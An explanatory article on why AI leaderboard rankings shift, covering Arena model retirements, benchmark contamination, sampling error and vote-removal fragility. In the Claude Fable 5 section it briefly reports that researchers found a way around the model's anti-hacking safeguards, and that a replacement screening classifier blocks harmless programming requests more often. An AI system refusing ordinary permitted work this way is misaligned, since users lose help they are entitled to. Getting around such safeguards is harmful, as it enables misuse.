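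D's departure also changes the order of the remaining models. B beats D in 90% of battles on the first kind of prompt but only 20% on the second. Once D has gone, B keeps its wins from the first kind and avoids the losses it would have had on the second, so it overtakes A. The final order is B, A, C, D. In Singh and colleagues' simulation, retirement likewise put A and D too low and B and C too high.

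The simulation uses extreme probabilities. Few real pairs of models are likely to go from 90–10 to 20–80 when the subject changes, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it reorders Arena. It also treats the ranking over the whole history as the true one. The second kind of prompt matters more to someone who wants to use a model today, and on those prompts the order is A, D, B, C. Continuing to collect votes on every model would not have produced that ranking either.

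A second simulation by Singh and colleagues covers models that have no opponents in common. If no chain of battles connects two groups of models, the regression cannot place them on one scale, because adding 100 points to every model in one group changes no prediction for the battles that took place. Arena was far from that state in the period Chen and colleagues studied. Among the 106 fixed models in their data, 2,231 pairs met at least once, about 40% of all possible pairs. The more realistic concern is that models are retired while the mix of prompts is changing.

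Singh and colleagues also examined how openly Arena retires models. Arena's code listed 47 as retired, but 205 of its 243 public models had averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025. The researchers call these 205 "silently deprecated", though some must also be among the 47 listed, since the two groups add up to 252. They also report that about 87% of the 124 open-weight or open-source models had disappeared without notice, and that these made up 64% of all such cases. That implies roughly 170 unannounced retirements, more than three times the number Arena had listed.

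Among open models, 88–89% were no longer being put to a vote, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this.

Arena replied that it would mark retired models and explain more clearly how it retires them. It also listed several claims in the paper that it considered false, but these did not include the count of retired models or the retirement simulation. In its changelog, Arena now refers readers to a public list of retirements and announces some of them directly, such as the removal of Muse Spark from the programming leaderboard in June 2026.

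In the same reply, Arena promised to label some new scores as provisional. Developers can test several unreleased versions of a model on Arena under made-up names, then release the one that did best. Even identical versions get different scores by chance, so the winner has probably had some luck, and its score will tend to fall as new votes come in. For the best of 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, Singh and colleagues estimate that luck adds about 18 points on average, while Arena estimates about 11.

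On 18 September 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" tag for any model that it tested anonymously before release. The tag stays until the model has "enough fresh votes". Arena had first planned to apply it only when a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. A model that drops a few places soon after launch may do so because its early score was partly luck, or because users are now giving it different prompts, even though the model itself is no worse.

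### A different model under the same name

The model version or endpoint behind a leaderboard name can change. In March 2026, Arena gave an older version of the image generator grok-imagine-image a dated name and used the undated name for the latest version. Arena had been accessing two other image models through an outside hosting company, and in August it replaced their scores with scores from the developer's own endpoints.

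The clearest case is Claude Fable 5. On 12 July 2026, Arena recalculated the model's scores on its programming, vision, document and search leaderboards, using only votes from 1 July onward. The changelog gives no reason, but the date matches a change in the service.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June. Three days later the US government placed export controls on it, after researchers at Amazon had found a way around its safeguards against misuse in hacking. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, and Arena (2026) announced the same day that Fable 5 was back in its battles.

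The service returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique from the Amazon report. When it blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming and debugging. From 1 July, more of the answers under Fable 5's name could therefore come from another model, and people who voted in June had judged a version of the service that was no longer available.

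This is probably why Arena discarded the earlier votes, but it doesn't explain everything. Opus 4.8 was already substituting for Fable 5 in June, at least in some set-ups. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, listed a test result for "Claude Fable 5" with "Opus 4.8 Fallback" on 11 June, the day before the suspension. The new classifier therefore seems to have changed how often the substitution happens, rather than introduced it. It is also unclear why Arena recalculated the vision and document scores but not the text scores, when the side effects Anthropic described concern programming.

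Substituting even a small share of a model's answers can change its rank. Suppose Fable 5 would win 60% of its battles and Opus 4.8 would win 50% against the same opponents. If the classifier diverts one request in ten to Opus 4.8, the win rate under Fable 5's name falls to 59%, which lowers its rating by 7 points. Fable 5 would still have kept its place on the programming leaderboard, where Doroshenko recorded it at 1,665 on 11 June, 98 points ahead of the next model. Among the leading text models, where places 3 to 10 span 11 points, the same drop could move a model down several places.

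Discarding the June votes solves the problem only until Anthropic next adjusts its classifiers. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can do this at any time, so any score that includes the classifiers' effect can change too. This is true even when testers use a dated snapshot of the model, because the snapshot doesn't include the classifiers in front of it.

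## Do rankings change when the test questions are newer than the models?

Rankings can change, because some models were trained on the older questions. Many static benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers, and developers train language models on web text. A model trained on a question may recall the answer instead of working it out, a problem known as contamination.

Contamination can change the ranking of models when some have seen more of the questions than others. Suppose model A can solve 70% of a benchmark's questions without having seen them, and model B can solve 65%. If B has memorised the answers to a fifth of the questions, it gets all of those right and 65% of the rest, so it scores 72% and ranks above A. If both had memorised the same fifth, A would still lead, by 76% to 72%.

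Real models differ by more than this. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base contained leaked solutions to 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base contained leaked solutions to 9%. The paper proposes a corrected score that counts every leaked question as wrong. This removes the advantage from leaks but overcorrects, since ERNIE could then score at most 4% on HumanEval, however well it programs.

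An experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much leaked questions raise scores. The researchers trained copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on different material and tested them on six benchmarks.

| Training material | Average of six benchmarks | AIME 2025 | Minerva Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15,000 clean examples | 42.5% | 21.7% | 34.0% |
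| 10,000 clean examples, plus the test questions three times over | 53.3% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| 1.2 million clean examples | 61.2% | 60.0% | 37.5% |

The copy that had seen the test questions beat the one with 1.2 million clean examples on Minerva Math and on GPQA-Diamond, a science benchmark, but was well behind on average. Seeing the questions made no difference on AMC 2023, a maths contest.

### Scoring models by the date of the question

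Outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, but developers often publish a training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A tester can score each model separately on questions published before and after its cutoff. To rank several models fairly, the tester needs questions published after all their cutoffs. The tester can then compare that ranking with the one from older questions.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) made this method well known. The researchers collected 511 problems from contests on three programming sites, dated May 2023 to May 2024, and tested 52 models. A model's score was the share of its programs that passed every test.

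DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model fell the most. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month it was released. Mistral's Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024, its cutoff, and 28.3% on later ones. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published from November 2023 onward, just after its cutoff. GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no drastic change.

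The monthly figures are rough because LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, which gives a score near 50% a margin of error of about 23 points. Chance alone could not explain a drop from 60% to zero, but the true drop was probably smaller. The DeepSeek model still solved 39% of the easy problems from all three sites since September.

Jain and colleagues then ranked all the models on problems published since September 2023. This removed the problems DeepSeek's models had probably seen, but not all of those GPT-4o might have seen. GPT-4o came first with 41.9%. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, whose cutoff was six months earlier than GPT-4o's, was just behind with 41.1%. If the problems were spread evenly over the months, an advantage of about 4 points on those from September and October would account for GPT-4o's whole lead.

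Models also ranked differently on LiveCodeBench than on an extended version of HumanEval. CodeQwen and a smaller DeepSeek model beat Claude 3 Sonnet on the extended HumanEval but trailed it by more than 20 points on LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that such models were overfitted to HumanEval. But the two benchmarks also contain different kinds of problems, so exposure to HumanEval's questions may not explain the whole reversal.

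### Two rankings of the same forecasters

A cleaner comparison keeps the type of question the same. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for the probability that statements based on questions from the prediction site Manifold Markets would turn out true. The main set had 208 questions, resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. A second set had 94 questions, 48 of them also in the main set, all resolved after 1 September 2025, which was after every model's cutoff.

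The rank correlation between the two sets was 0.53. The table shows the largest moves that Douven reports.

| Model | Cutoff | Main-set questions resolved before cutoff | Rank on main set | Rank on newer set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 155 | 2 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | September 2024 | 27 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-5.2 | September 2024 | 27 | 7 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-chat | November 2024 | 44 | 9 | 5 |
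| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 0 | 14 | 6 |

Four of these moves are consistent with exposure having distorted the first ranking. Claude Opus, which fell, could have learned the outcomes of three-quarters of the main set, while the three models that rose could have learned few or none. GPT-5.4 Mini doesn't fit, because it fell seven places despite having no more exposure than GPT-5.2.

Chance may account for some of these moves, and Douven acknowledges that 94 questions are too few for a stable ranking. The forecasts were also poor. Douven scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), so lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25, and all 15 models did worse on both sets. The newer ranking may therefore reflect which models avoided overconfident mistakes more than which could foresee events.

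### Benchmarks that keep adding questions

Several benchmarks now add new questions regularly. *LiveBench* (2024) replaces about a sixth of its questions each month, so the whole set turns over in roughly six months. *Position* (2026) analyzes 58 models on the benchmark's 21 question sets. Even right after an update, about five-sixths of the questions are older. Because the data are public, a newly trained model may have seen many of these older questions.

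In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) test models on mathematics contests soon after the contests take place. They found strong signs of contamination in the 2024 edition of AIME, an American school contest. For 2025, they tested more than 50 models on 162 problems. On four contests held between February and May, GPT-5 led with an average of 91.3%, ahead of Grok 4 Fast with 90.6%. But GPT-5 came out after those contests, so its training data could have included them. MathArena marks such results with a warning about this risk, which is not evidence that the model saw the problems.

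The advantage on older questions also differs between leading models. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs scored 1.01 points higher on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, compared with 0.44 points for OpenAI's o3 and 0.40 for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini's extra advantage of about 0.6 points could rank it above a model that does better on new problems. But the three models have different cutoffs, so these figures compare different groups of problems, and only 29 problems were newer than all three.

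In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) collected real programming tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub. They tested every model with the same simple agent program on 294 tasks from 169 projects. After comparing the results with those on SWE-bench Verified, an older fixed set, they concluded that contamination may have inflated some models' scores there. Their own tasks will not stay unseen either, because the 294 are part of a public collection of more than 21,000 tasks that the team offers as training material.

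New contests can test other skills as well. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025), for example, enlisted olympiad medallists to judge models on competitive programming.

### Keeping the questions secret

Another way to keep questions out of training data is not to publish them. In *LLMEval-Fair*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 60 models from June 2023 to December 2025, typically testing each within a week of its release. They collected 78,009 questions from Chinese university finals and postgraduate entrance exams, then used a language model to create variants, for a total of more than 220,000. Each model answers a fresh random sample of 1,000 questions in ten subjects, and GPT-4o grades the answers. Among the 17 models the paper examines in detail, Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored highest, with 93.7 out of 100, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 91.2, while GPT-4o scored 82.5.

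The researchers compared their ranking with two public exam benchmarks, C-Eval and AGIEval, but only for six models. They also looked for signs of memorisation by blanking out parts of questions and counting how many each model could restore.

| Model | Rank on LLMEval-Fair | Rank on C-Eval | Rank on AGIEval | Restored, C-Eval (of 1,000) | Restored, LLMEval-Fair (of 1,000) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
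| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 | not given | not given |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 136 | 80 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 3 | 1 | 2 | 117 | 76 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4 | 5 | 5 | 72 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 224 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 6 | 6 | 62 | 48 |

C-Eval reverses the order of four of the 15 pairs of models, and AGIEval reverses two. Spearman's ρ calculated from these ranks is 0.60 for C-Eval and 0.89 for AGIEval, but the paper reports 0.66 for C-Eval, and 0.71 and 0.66 for the English and Chinese parts of AGIEval. Whichever figures are right, six models are too few to establish how closely the rankings agree.

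Zhang, Shen and colleagues attribute the differences to contamination, arguing that the two models C-Eval ranks too high, Claude Sonnet 4 and Doubao-1.5-Pro, restored the most text. But by the paper's own counts, DeepSeek-V3 restored more C-Eval text than Doubao, yet C-Eval ranks it two places lower than LLMEval-Fair does. Claude also restored 179 blanks in the private questions, so many of the 224 it restored in C-Eval may be skilled guesses. The rankings could differ simply because LLMEval-Fair asks different questions and also grades explanations.

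The private questions came from existing exams, and some may have been online before the researchers collected them. The team has since published the whole bank, so it can't serve as a secret test for future models.

### Are the newer questions simply harder?

A drop in a model's scores after its training cutoff doesn't prove contamination, because contest organisers may have set harder problems over time. Models would then do worse on newer problems even if the older ones were not in their training data. Harder problems can also change the rankings, since some models handle them better than others.

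Newer questions can also be easier. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 1,643 questions from mathematics and physics papers spanning 26 months. Eight models averaged 2.2 points higher on questions from papers newer than their cutoffs. The researchers suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results. When they instead tested models on paper abstracts with words blanked out, most scores were lower on abstracts newer than the cutoff. An AI judge scored three older models 3.5 to 5.3 points lower on the newer abstracts.

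The same researchers had a model reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the original programs still solved them. GPT-4 and GPT-4o then no longer did clearly worse on the newer problems. Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that comparing scores by problem date is a fragile test. I think their result also makes it less likely that the models had done worse on the newer LiveCodeBench problems because those problems were harder. Rewording a problem should not change how difficult the required program is, but it may make a memorised solution harder to recall. However, the rewording might have made the newer problems easier, and the experiment covered only two models.

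Finding no fall in scores does not prove that a model is free of contamination either. Zhang, Dev and colleagues also tested OLMo 2, an open model, on questions from 40 papers known to be in its training data. They used a method that estimates which training documents most influenced an answer. It ranked the source paper first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions that a language model had written from the same papers.

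*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) measures memorisation with a score called CoDeC, which does not rely on the share of correct answers. For six models, the median score was 5 to 15 percentage points lower on benchmark editions from after the training cutoff than on earlier ones. This supports the idea that models rely more on memory for older questions, but it does not show how many places they gain in the rankings as a result.

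### A comparison that separates the causes

To distinguish exposure from difficulty, a tester needs models with different training cutoffs and two groups of questions. Suppose one model's training data end in January and another's in July. Only the second model's data could include questions published between those months, and neither model's data could include questions published after July.

Say the July model scores 80% on the first group and 60% on the second, while the January model scores 62% and 52%. The January model's fall of 10 points estimates how much harder the later questions are. The July model fell by 20 points, so exposure accounts for the other 10:

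effect of exposure = (80 − 60) − (62 − 52) = 10 points

This assumes that harder questions would have lowered both models' scores by the same number of points. Comparing more models with different cutoffs makes the assumption easier to check. If the questions suddenly became harder, all the models should do worse from the same date, whereas if exposure is the cause, each should do worse from its own cutoff. The LiveCodeBench results fit the second pattern better, since scores fell in September 2023 for DeepSeek's models and in November for GPT-4o, while GPT-4 Turbo's stayed fairly steady.

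Douven's data allow a similar check. Four of the five small models that ran on a local computer had cutoffs before any of the questions were resolved. The five models' averaged forecast scored 0.345 on the main set and 0.340 on the newer one, so the newer questions were no harder for them. The larger models' averaged forecast worsened from 0.254 to 0.312. This difference points to exposure, but the small models did worse than a constant answer of 50% even on the main set, so their scores may not show whether the questions became harder.

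A stronger test would give every model both the original and a reworded version of each question. If the July model's extra advantage disappeared with the new wording while the January model's scores stayed the same, memory of the original text would be the likely cause. The tester would also have to combine several months of questions to reduce noise, and rank the models only on questions newer than the latest cutoff. None of the studies above did all of this.

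Even this design depends on accurate cutoff dates, and the published dates are often approximate. Douven moved all the dates by a month in each direction and got similar results. That check would not detect a case where a developer had added newer test questions in a later round of training without updating the published date.

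## How much of a ranking depends on which prompts and votes were sampled?

Even if the models, voters and kinds of prompts stayed the same, a different random sample of prompts or votes would produce a somewhat different ranking. This sampling error often leaves first place undecided. A ranking can also be fragile in the sense that removing a few particular votes would reverse it. On one Arena dataset, removing two of the 57,477 votes was enough to change the leader, mostly because the top two models were almost exactly tied.

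### Two copies of the same model

In March 2025, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were the same. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

Sampling error is enough to explain the 17-point gap. Each score had a margin of error of about ±21 points, so the difference between them had a margin of about ±30 (the square root of 21² + 21²). Two identical copies tested this way would end up at least 17 points apart about 27% of the time. Arena made the same objection in its reply, citing slightly different scores of 1,069 and 1,054, whose intervals also overlap. That part of the board was crowded, with four models between the two scores even though a 17-point lead means winning only 52.4% of battles.

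The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The 38-point gap slightly exceeds its margin of about ±34, so the versions may really have differed in quality. However, the researchers call these figures "the extreme ends of the scores obtained", which suggests a typical gap was smaller.

### Redrawing the questions

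Static benchmarks have the same problem, because their questions are a sample of those the testers could have asked. Researchers can estimate the effect by bootstrapping the questions, as Arena used to do with battles, and ranking the models again on each resampled set.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) did this for 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?*. On one of them, SWE-bench Verified, 173 entries had attempted 500 programming tasks. Each entry was a model combined with the software that runs it. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%, and the third solved two fewer tasks. In 5,000 redrawn sets of tasks, the two leaders came first 30.5% and 29.0% of the time, and the third entry came first 26.4% of the time.

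The researchers also gave each entry a range of ranks that covered at least 80% of its results. The ranges of the top 13 entries all included sixth place, so the researchers put these entries in one top tier. With 95% ranges, the tier grew to 24 entries.

These figures somewhat exaggerate how unstable the ranking is. Each redrawn set had only 268 tasks, because the usual method of drawing full-sized sets can be unreliable when models are nearly tied. Scores on 268 tasks vary about 1.4 times as much as scores on 500, so the models change order more often.

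Sampling error also makes the winning score too high on average, because the top model has usually had some luck with the questions. This is called the winner's curse. To estimate it, Xu and colleagues compared the winner's score on each redrawn set with the same model's score on the full benchmark, then scaled the difference to the full number of tasks. They checked the method by picking winners on one half of the tasks and scoring them on the other. For first-place models, the average error was 2.38 percentage points before the correction and 0.73 after it. The table shows results for seven of the benchmarks.

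| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Leader's score | Corrected score | Entries in top tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 114 | 7 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 1 |
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
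| LiveBench, all tasks | 318 | 81 | 77.6 | 77.4 | 1 |
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. Xu and colleagues conclude that a new record should exceed the old one by more than the estimated luck. That may be too strict. The old record was also a winning score, so it was probably inflated too, and some of the luck cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

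### When the order is clear

A benchmark can identify a leader without thousands of tasks if the lead is large. *TraceDance* (2026), a test of AI agents built from records of real use, ranks nine models on 107 small benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 came first in 99.9% of 5,000 redrawn sets, while the next four models could each have finished anywhere from second to fourth or fifth.

The leader's pass rate of 33.5% had an interval of 28.7% to 38.2%, which overlaps the runner-up's interval of 24.8% to 34.0%. Yet the interval for the 4.2-point lead was 1.7 to 6.6 points, entirely above zero. Both models attempted the same tasks, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores and left the gap much the same. So when models are tested on the same tasks, the interval around the difference in their scores is more informative than their two separate intervals.

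Neighbouring models are much harder to separate. In the code evaluation reported in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), only 3 of 15 neighbouring pairs were distinguishable at the 95% level. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), which ranks 11 programming agents by head-to-head matches, no neighbouring pair was. The ranking still separated strong agents from weak ones, since the top six all had rank ranges within 1 to 7 and the bottom three within 8 to 11.

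Even a large number of questions may not be enough to reliably order models with adjacent ranks. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, examined 395 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged accuracy on six benchmarks with 28,659 questions in total. Of the 394 score gaps between adjacent models, 391 were too small to be statistically significant. With so many models on one list, most adjacent models are bound to have similar scores.

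The same researchers fitted scores to 135,632 public Arena battles between 52 models. The leader was 2.47 standard errors ahead of the runner-up, a lead unlikely to be due to chance, but most other gaps near the top were between 0.04 and 1.4 standard errors.

Arena's rank spread is meant to show this uncertainty. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) uses a public Arena dataset of about 140,000 votes to compare it with stricter ranges designed to be right for every model at once. The stricter ranges were identical to Arena's for about half the models and wider for the rest. A rule that is cautious for comparing two models can therefore still give ranges that are too narrow for a whole list.

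### How testing several versions turns luck into an advantage

When a developer releases the best of several versions tested on Arena, that version's score is partly luck, as explained earlier. Suppose all the versions are equally good and each score has an independent random error with standard error s. The best score will then exceed the true value by, on average,

expected luck = c × s

where c depends on the number of versions. It is 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. For the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, s was about 11 points, so the better copy should have gained about 6 points from luck. Its actual score was 8.5 points above the average of the two.

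For 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives about 14 points, which is between the two estimates reported earlier, 11 from Arena and 18 from Singh and colleagues. The current leader's margin of ±10 with 4,255 votes implies a standard error of about 6 points at 3,000 votes, which the formula multiplies by 2.25.

Arena describes the gain as minimal, but in the top ten listed earlier, 11 points separate third place from tenth.

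Arena also argues that the gain disappears as new votes dilute it. If Arena pools old and new votes, the remaining luck is roughly

remaining luck = initial luck × old votes / (old votes + new votes)

An advantage of 11 points at 3,000 votes shrinks to 6.6 points after 2,000 more votes, and to 1.1 points once the total reaches 30,000. Arena first planned to remove its "provisional" label after 2,000 new votes, when more than half of the advantage would have remained.

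Singh and colleagues also published much larger estimates of the gain: about 100 points for 10 versions in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation behind these figures drew scores from a bell curve around 1,200, so the result depended on how wide the researchers had made the curve. Arena also pointed out that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions. If one version is truly better, choosing it is a proper use of a leaderboard.

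That objection is sound, but a developer that submits several versions still has an advantage over a rival that submits only one. Singh and colleagues counted 27 unreleased Meta models on Arena before the launch of Llama 4. If all 27 had been equally good, with 3,000 votes each, luck alone would have added about 12 points to the best score. Any real differences between them would have added more. Arena replied that its policy, published in March 2024, allows every developer to test several versions.

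On a static benchmark, luck usually adds less to the score of the version picked as best, because all the versions answer the same questions. An easy set of questions raises all their scores together, which doesn't help any one version stand out. If the errors in their scores have a correlation of r, the expected boost from luck is multiplied by √(1 − r).

The correlation r is hard to estimate because it depends on how the scores are combined. Yang and Chen trained five versions of a small Qwen model and compared their answers on two benchmarks. The correlation was about 0.90 across all questions together, but only 0.46 for the average of the two benchmark scores. The smaller benchmark, 1,319 maths problems, accounted for 91% of the random variation in that average, and the versions agreed less on those problems. A correlation of 0.90 reduces the expected luck to 32% of what it would be if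 the versions' results were independent, while a correlation of 0.46 reduces it only to 73%. On Arena, where each version gets different prompts and voters, the correlation was close to zero, so the reduction doesn't apply.

Outsiders rarely know how many versions of a model a developer tried, so Yang and Chen calculate how many undisclosed versions there could have been with the model's lead still statistically significant. For the top model on the Open LLM Leaderboard, that number was 17 if the versions' scores had a correlation of at least 0.56. It fell to 8 after allowing for uncertainty in the other inputs.

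### Finding the votes that decide a ranking

Sampling error concerns what would happen with other votes. Huang and colleagues instead asked how few of the existing votes they could remove to change the order. Trying every combination is impossible. According to MIT's *Study* (2026), a news article about the research, there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes from 57,000. The researchers use a shortcut:

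1. Give every vote a weight of 1 and fit the Bradley-Terry scores as usual. A weight of 0 would mean removing the vote.
2. Take two models on either side of the place in question, such as first and second, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
3. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote's weight changed slightly. This is the vote's influence.
4. Remove the votes that do most to keep the leading model ahead, up to a chosen limit such as 1% of the total.
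5. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has really changed. If not, move on to the next pair.

A vote's influence depends largely on how surprising it was. If a model had a 90% chance of winning and lost, the result differs from the prediction by 0.9. If it lost to an equal, the difference is 0.5. Losses to much weaker opponents therefore lower a model's score the most.

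The last step rules out false alarms, but the method can miss fragile rankings. It adds up the effects of single votes, so it may overlook votes that matter only in combination. The true minimum number of votes can therefore be lower than the number the method finds.

The researchers applied the method to several public datasets. They tested both the model with the highest score and the leading group, which consists of the models that no other model clearly beats according to the confidence intervals. They also removed 1% of the votes at random, 100 times for each dataset.

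| Dataset and judges | Votes | Removed to change the leader | Removed to change the leading group | Leader unchanged after random removal of 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arena text, people | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 | 77% |
| Arena text, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 75 | 100% |
| Vision Arena, people | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 | 100% |
| WebDev Arena, people | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 160 | 100% |
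| Search Arena, people | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 25 | 100% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 2,400 | 40 (1.7%) | 40 | 100% |
| MT-bench, people | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 | 100% |

On the Arena text dataset, removing two votes moved GPT-4-0125-preview ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview into first place. (The paper is inconsistent about which model originally led, but 0125 lost both of the removed votes, so 1106 must have been first.) Removing three votes swapped fifth and sixth place, and removing one swapped tenth and eleventh.

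The WebDev row shows that the counts are not always minimums. One model was alone in the leading group, and the method removed 160 votes before another joined it. But removing 18 votes was enough for the second model to overtake the first, and their intervals must already have overlapped at that point.

### What the two votes prove

The random removals show how close the top two Arena models were. Removing 1% of votes at random typically shifts a score gap by only a tenth of its standard error, so for the leader to change in 23 of 100 trials, the lead must have been about 0.07 standard errors. With a new set of votes, the second model would have had an almost even chance of coming first, so it is not surprising that two carefully chosen votes could reverse the order.

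To test the role of close scores, Huang and colleagues excluded every battle involving the second-placed model. They then had to remove 38 votes to change the leader. When they excluded the models in second to fifth place, they had to remove 63. That is still only about 0.1% of the 57,477 votes, but many of those votes were on battles between other models and had little effect on the lead.

The researchers suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, mostly graduate students. However, it also compares only six models, which may be further apart in quality, and the study does not separate the effect of expert judges from the effect of larger gaps. Small gaps can make a ranking fragile even when every result is correct. NBA game results contain no careless votes, yet removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a Bradley-Terry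 ranking.

In their conference slides, Huang and colleagues repeat a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. This rule measures something different from a confidence interval, which narrows as votes are added even if the lead stays the same size. Suppose one model wins 514 of 1,000 battles against another, a lead of about 10 rating points. Removing 29 of its wins, or 2.9% of the votes, would put it behind. If it wins 51,400 of 100,000, the confidence interval is ten times narrower and clearly excludes a tie, but removing 2.8% of the votes would still reverse the order.

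Vote removal is more useful for small but statistically significant leads than for near-ties, which the confidence interval already shows are undecided. Confidence intervals usually treat votes as independent draws from one population, but on Arena the same person can vote many times. If a lead depends on 0.1% of the votes, a few careless or dishonest voters could have produced it, even if the interval is narrow.

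The method also identifies which votes to inspect. In the two votes that decided the Arena ranking, one user had asked how to package Python code and the other had asked which C++ projects would look good on a student's CV. Both users preferred the answer from a much lower-ranked model. GPT-5.1, asked to compare the answers, rated the losing one clearly better both times. Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, told MIT that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention or not known which answer was better.

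Deleting the two votes would still be wrong. The method searched only for votes that held the second model back, and the leader probably had some odd losses too. Removing mistakes on only one side would bias a ranking that had only been noisy. A fair clean-up would need a rule that identifies careless votes regardless of which model they help.

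## Do models change places on harder questions?

They can. Suppose model A solves 95% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones, while model B solves 90% and 50%. If h is the share of hard questions in a test, then

A's lead = 0.05 × (1 − h) − 0.10 × h = 0.05 − 0.15h

Model A leads as long as hard questions make up less than a third of the test. It beats Model B by 84% to 82% when a fifth of the questions are hard, but loses by 67.5% to 70% when half are hard.

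Real models also change rank, some by more than ten places. But these changes depend at least as much on the kind of task as on its difficulty, and harder prompts don't always widen the gaps between the leading models.

### Difficulty and discrimination

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for designing exams, gives each question its own difficulty. The chance that a model solves a question is

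P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − δ)))

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the question's difficulty and α is the question's discrimination. With α = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with the question in place of the opposing model. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and α sets how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. An ambiguous question has low discrimination because strong models miss it nearly as often as weak ones.

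The table applies the formula to two models with abilities of 1 and 2.

| Question | δ | α | Weaker model | Stronger model | Gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very easy | −3 | 1 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 |
| In between | 1.5 | 1 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| In between, more discriminating | 1.5 | 2 | 26.9% | 73.1% | 46.2 |
| Very hard | 6 | 1 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 1.1 |

One answer provides α² × P × (1 − P) of information about a model's ability. This amount is highest at P = 50% and falls to zero as P approaches 0% or 100%. For the weaker model, about 14 of the very easy questions would provide as much information as one question at its own level.

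A question that every model solves, or that none solves, adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If every model solves the same 60 of a benchmark's 100 questions and none solves another 20, the remaining 20 determine the ranking. A model that solves 12 of those 20 beats one that solves 8, but their published scores are 72% and 68%, a much smaller gap than the 60% and 40% they score on those 20 questions.

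### Asking easy questions more than once

When leading models solve nearly all of a benchmark, researchers usually write harder questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) instead used 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already got wrong. On a single try, the five best of 18 models scored between 96% and 98%. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and close variants of a question.

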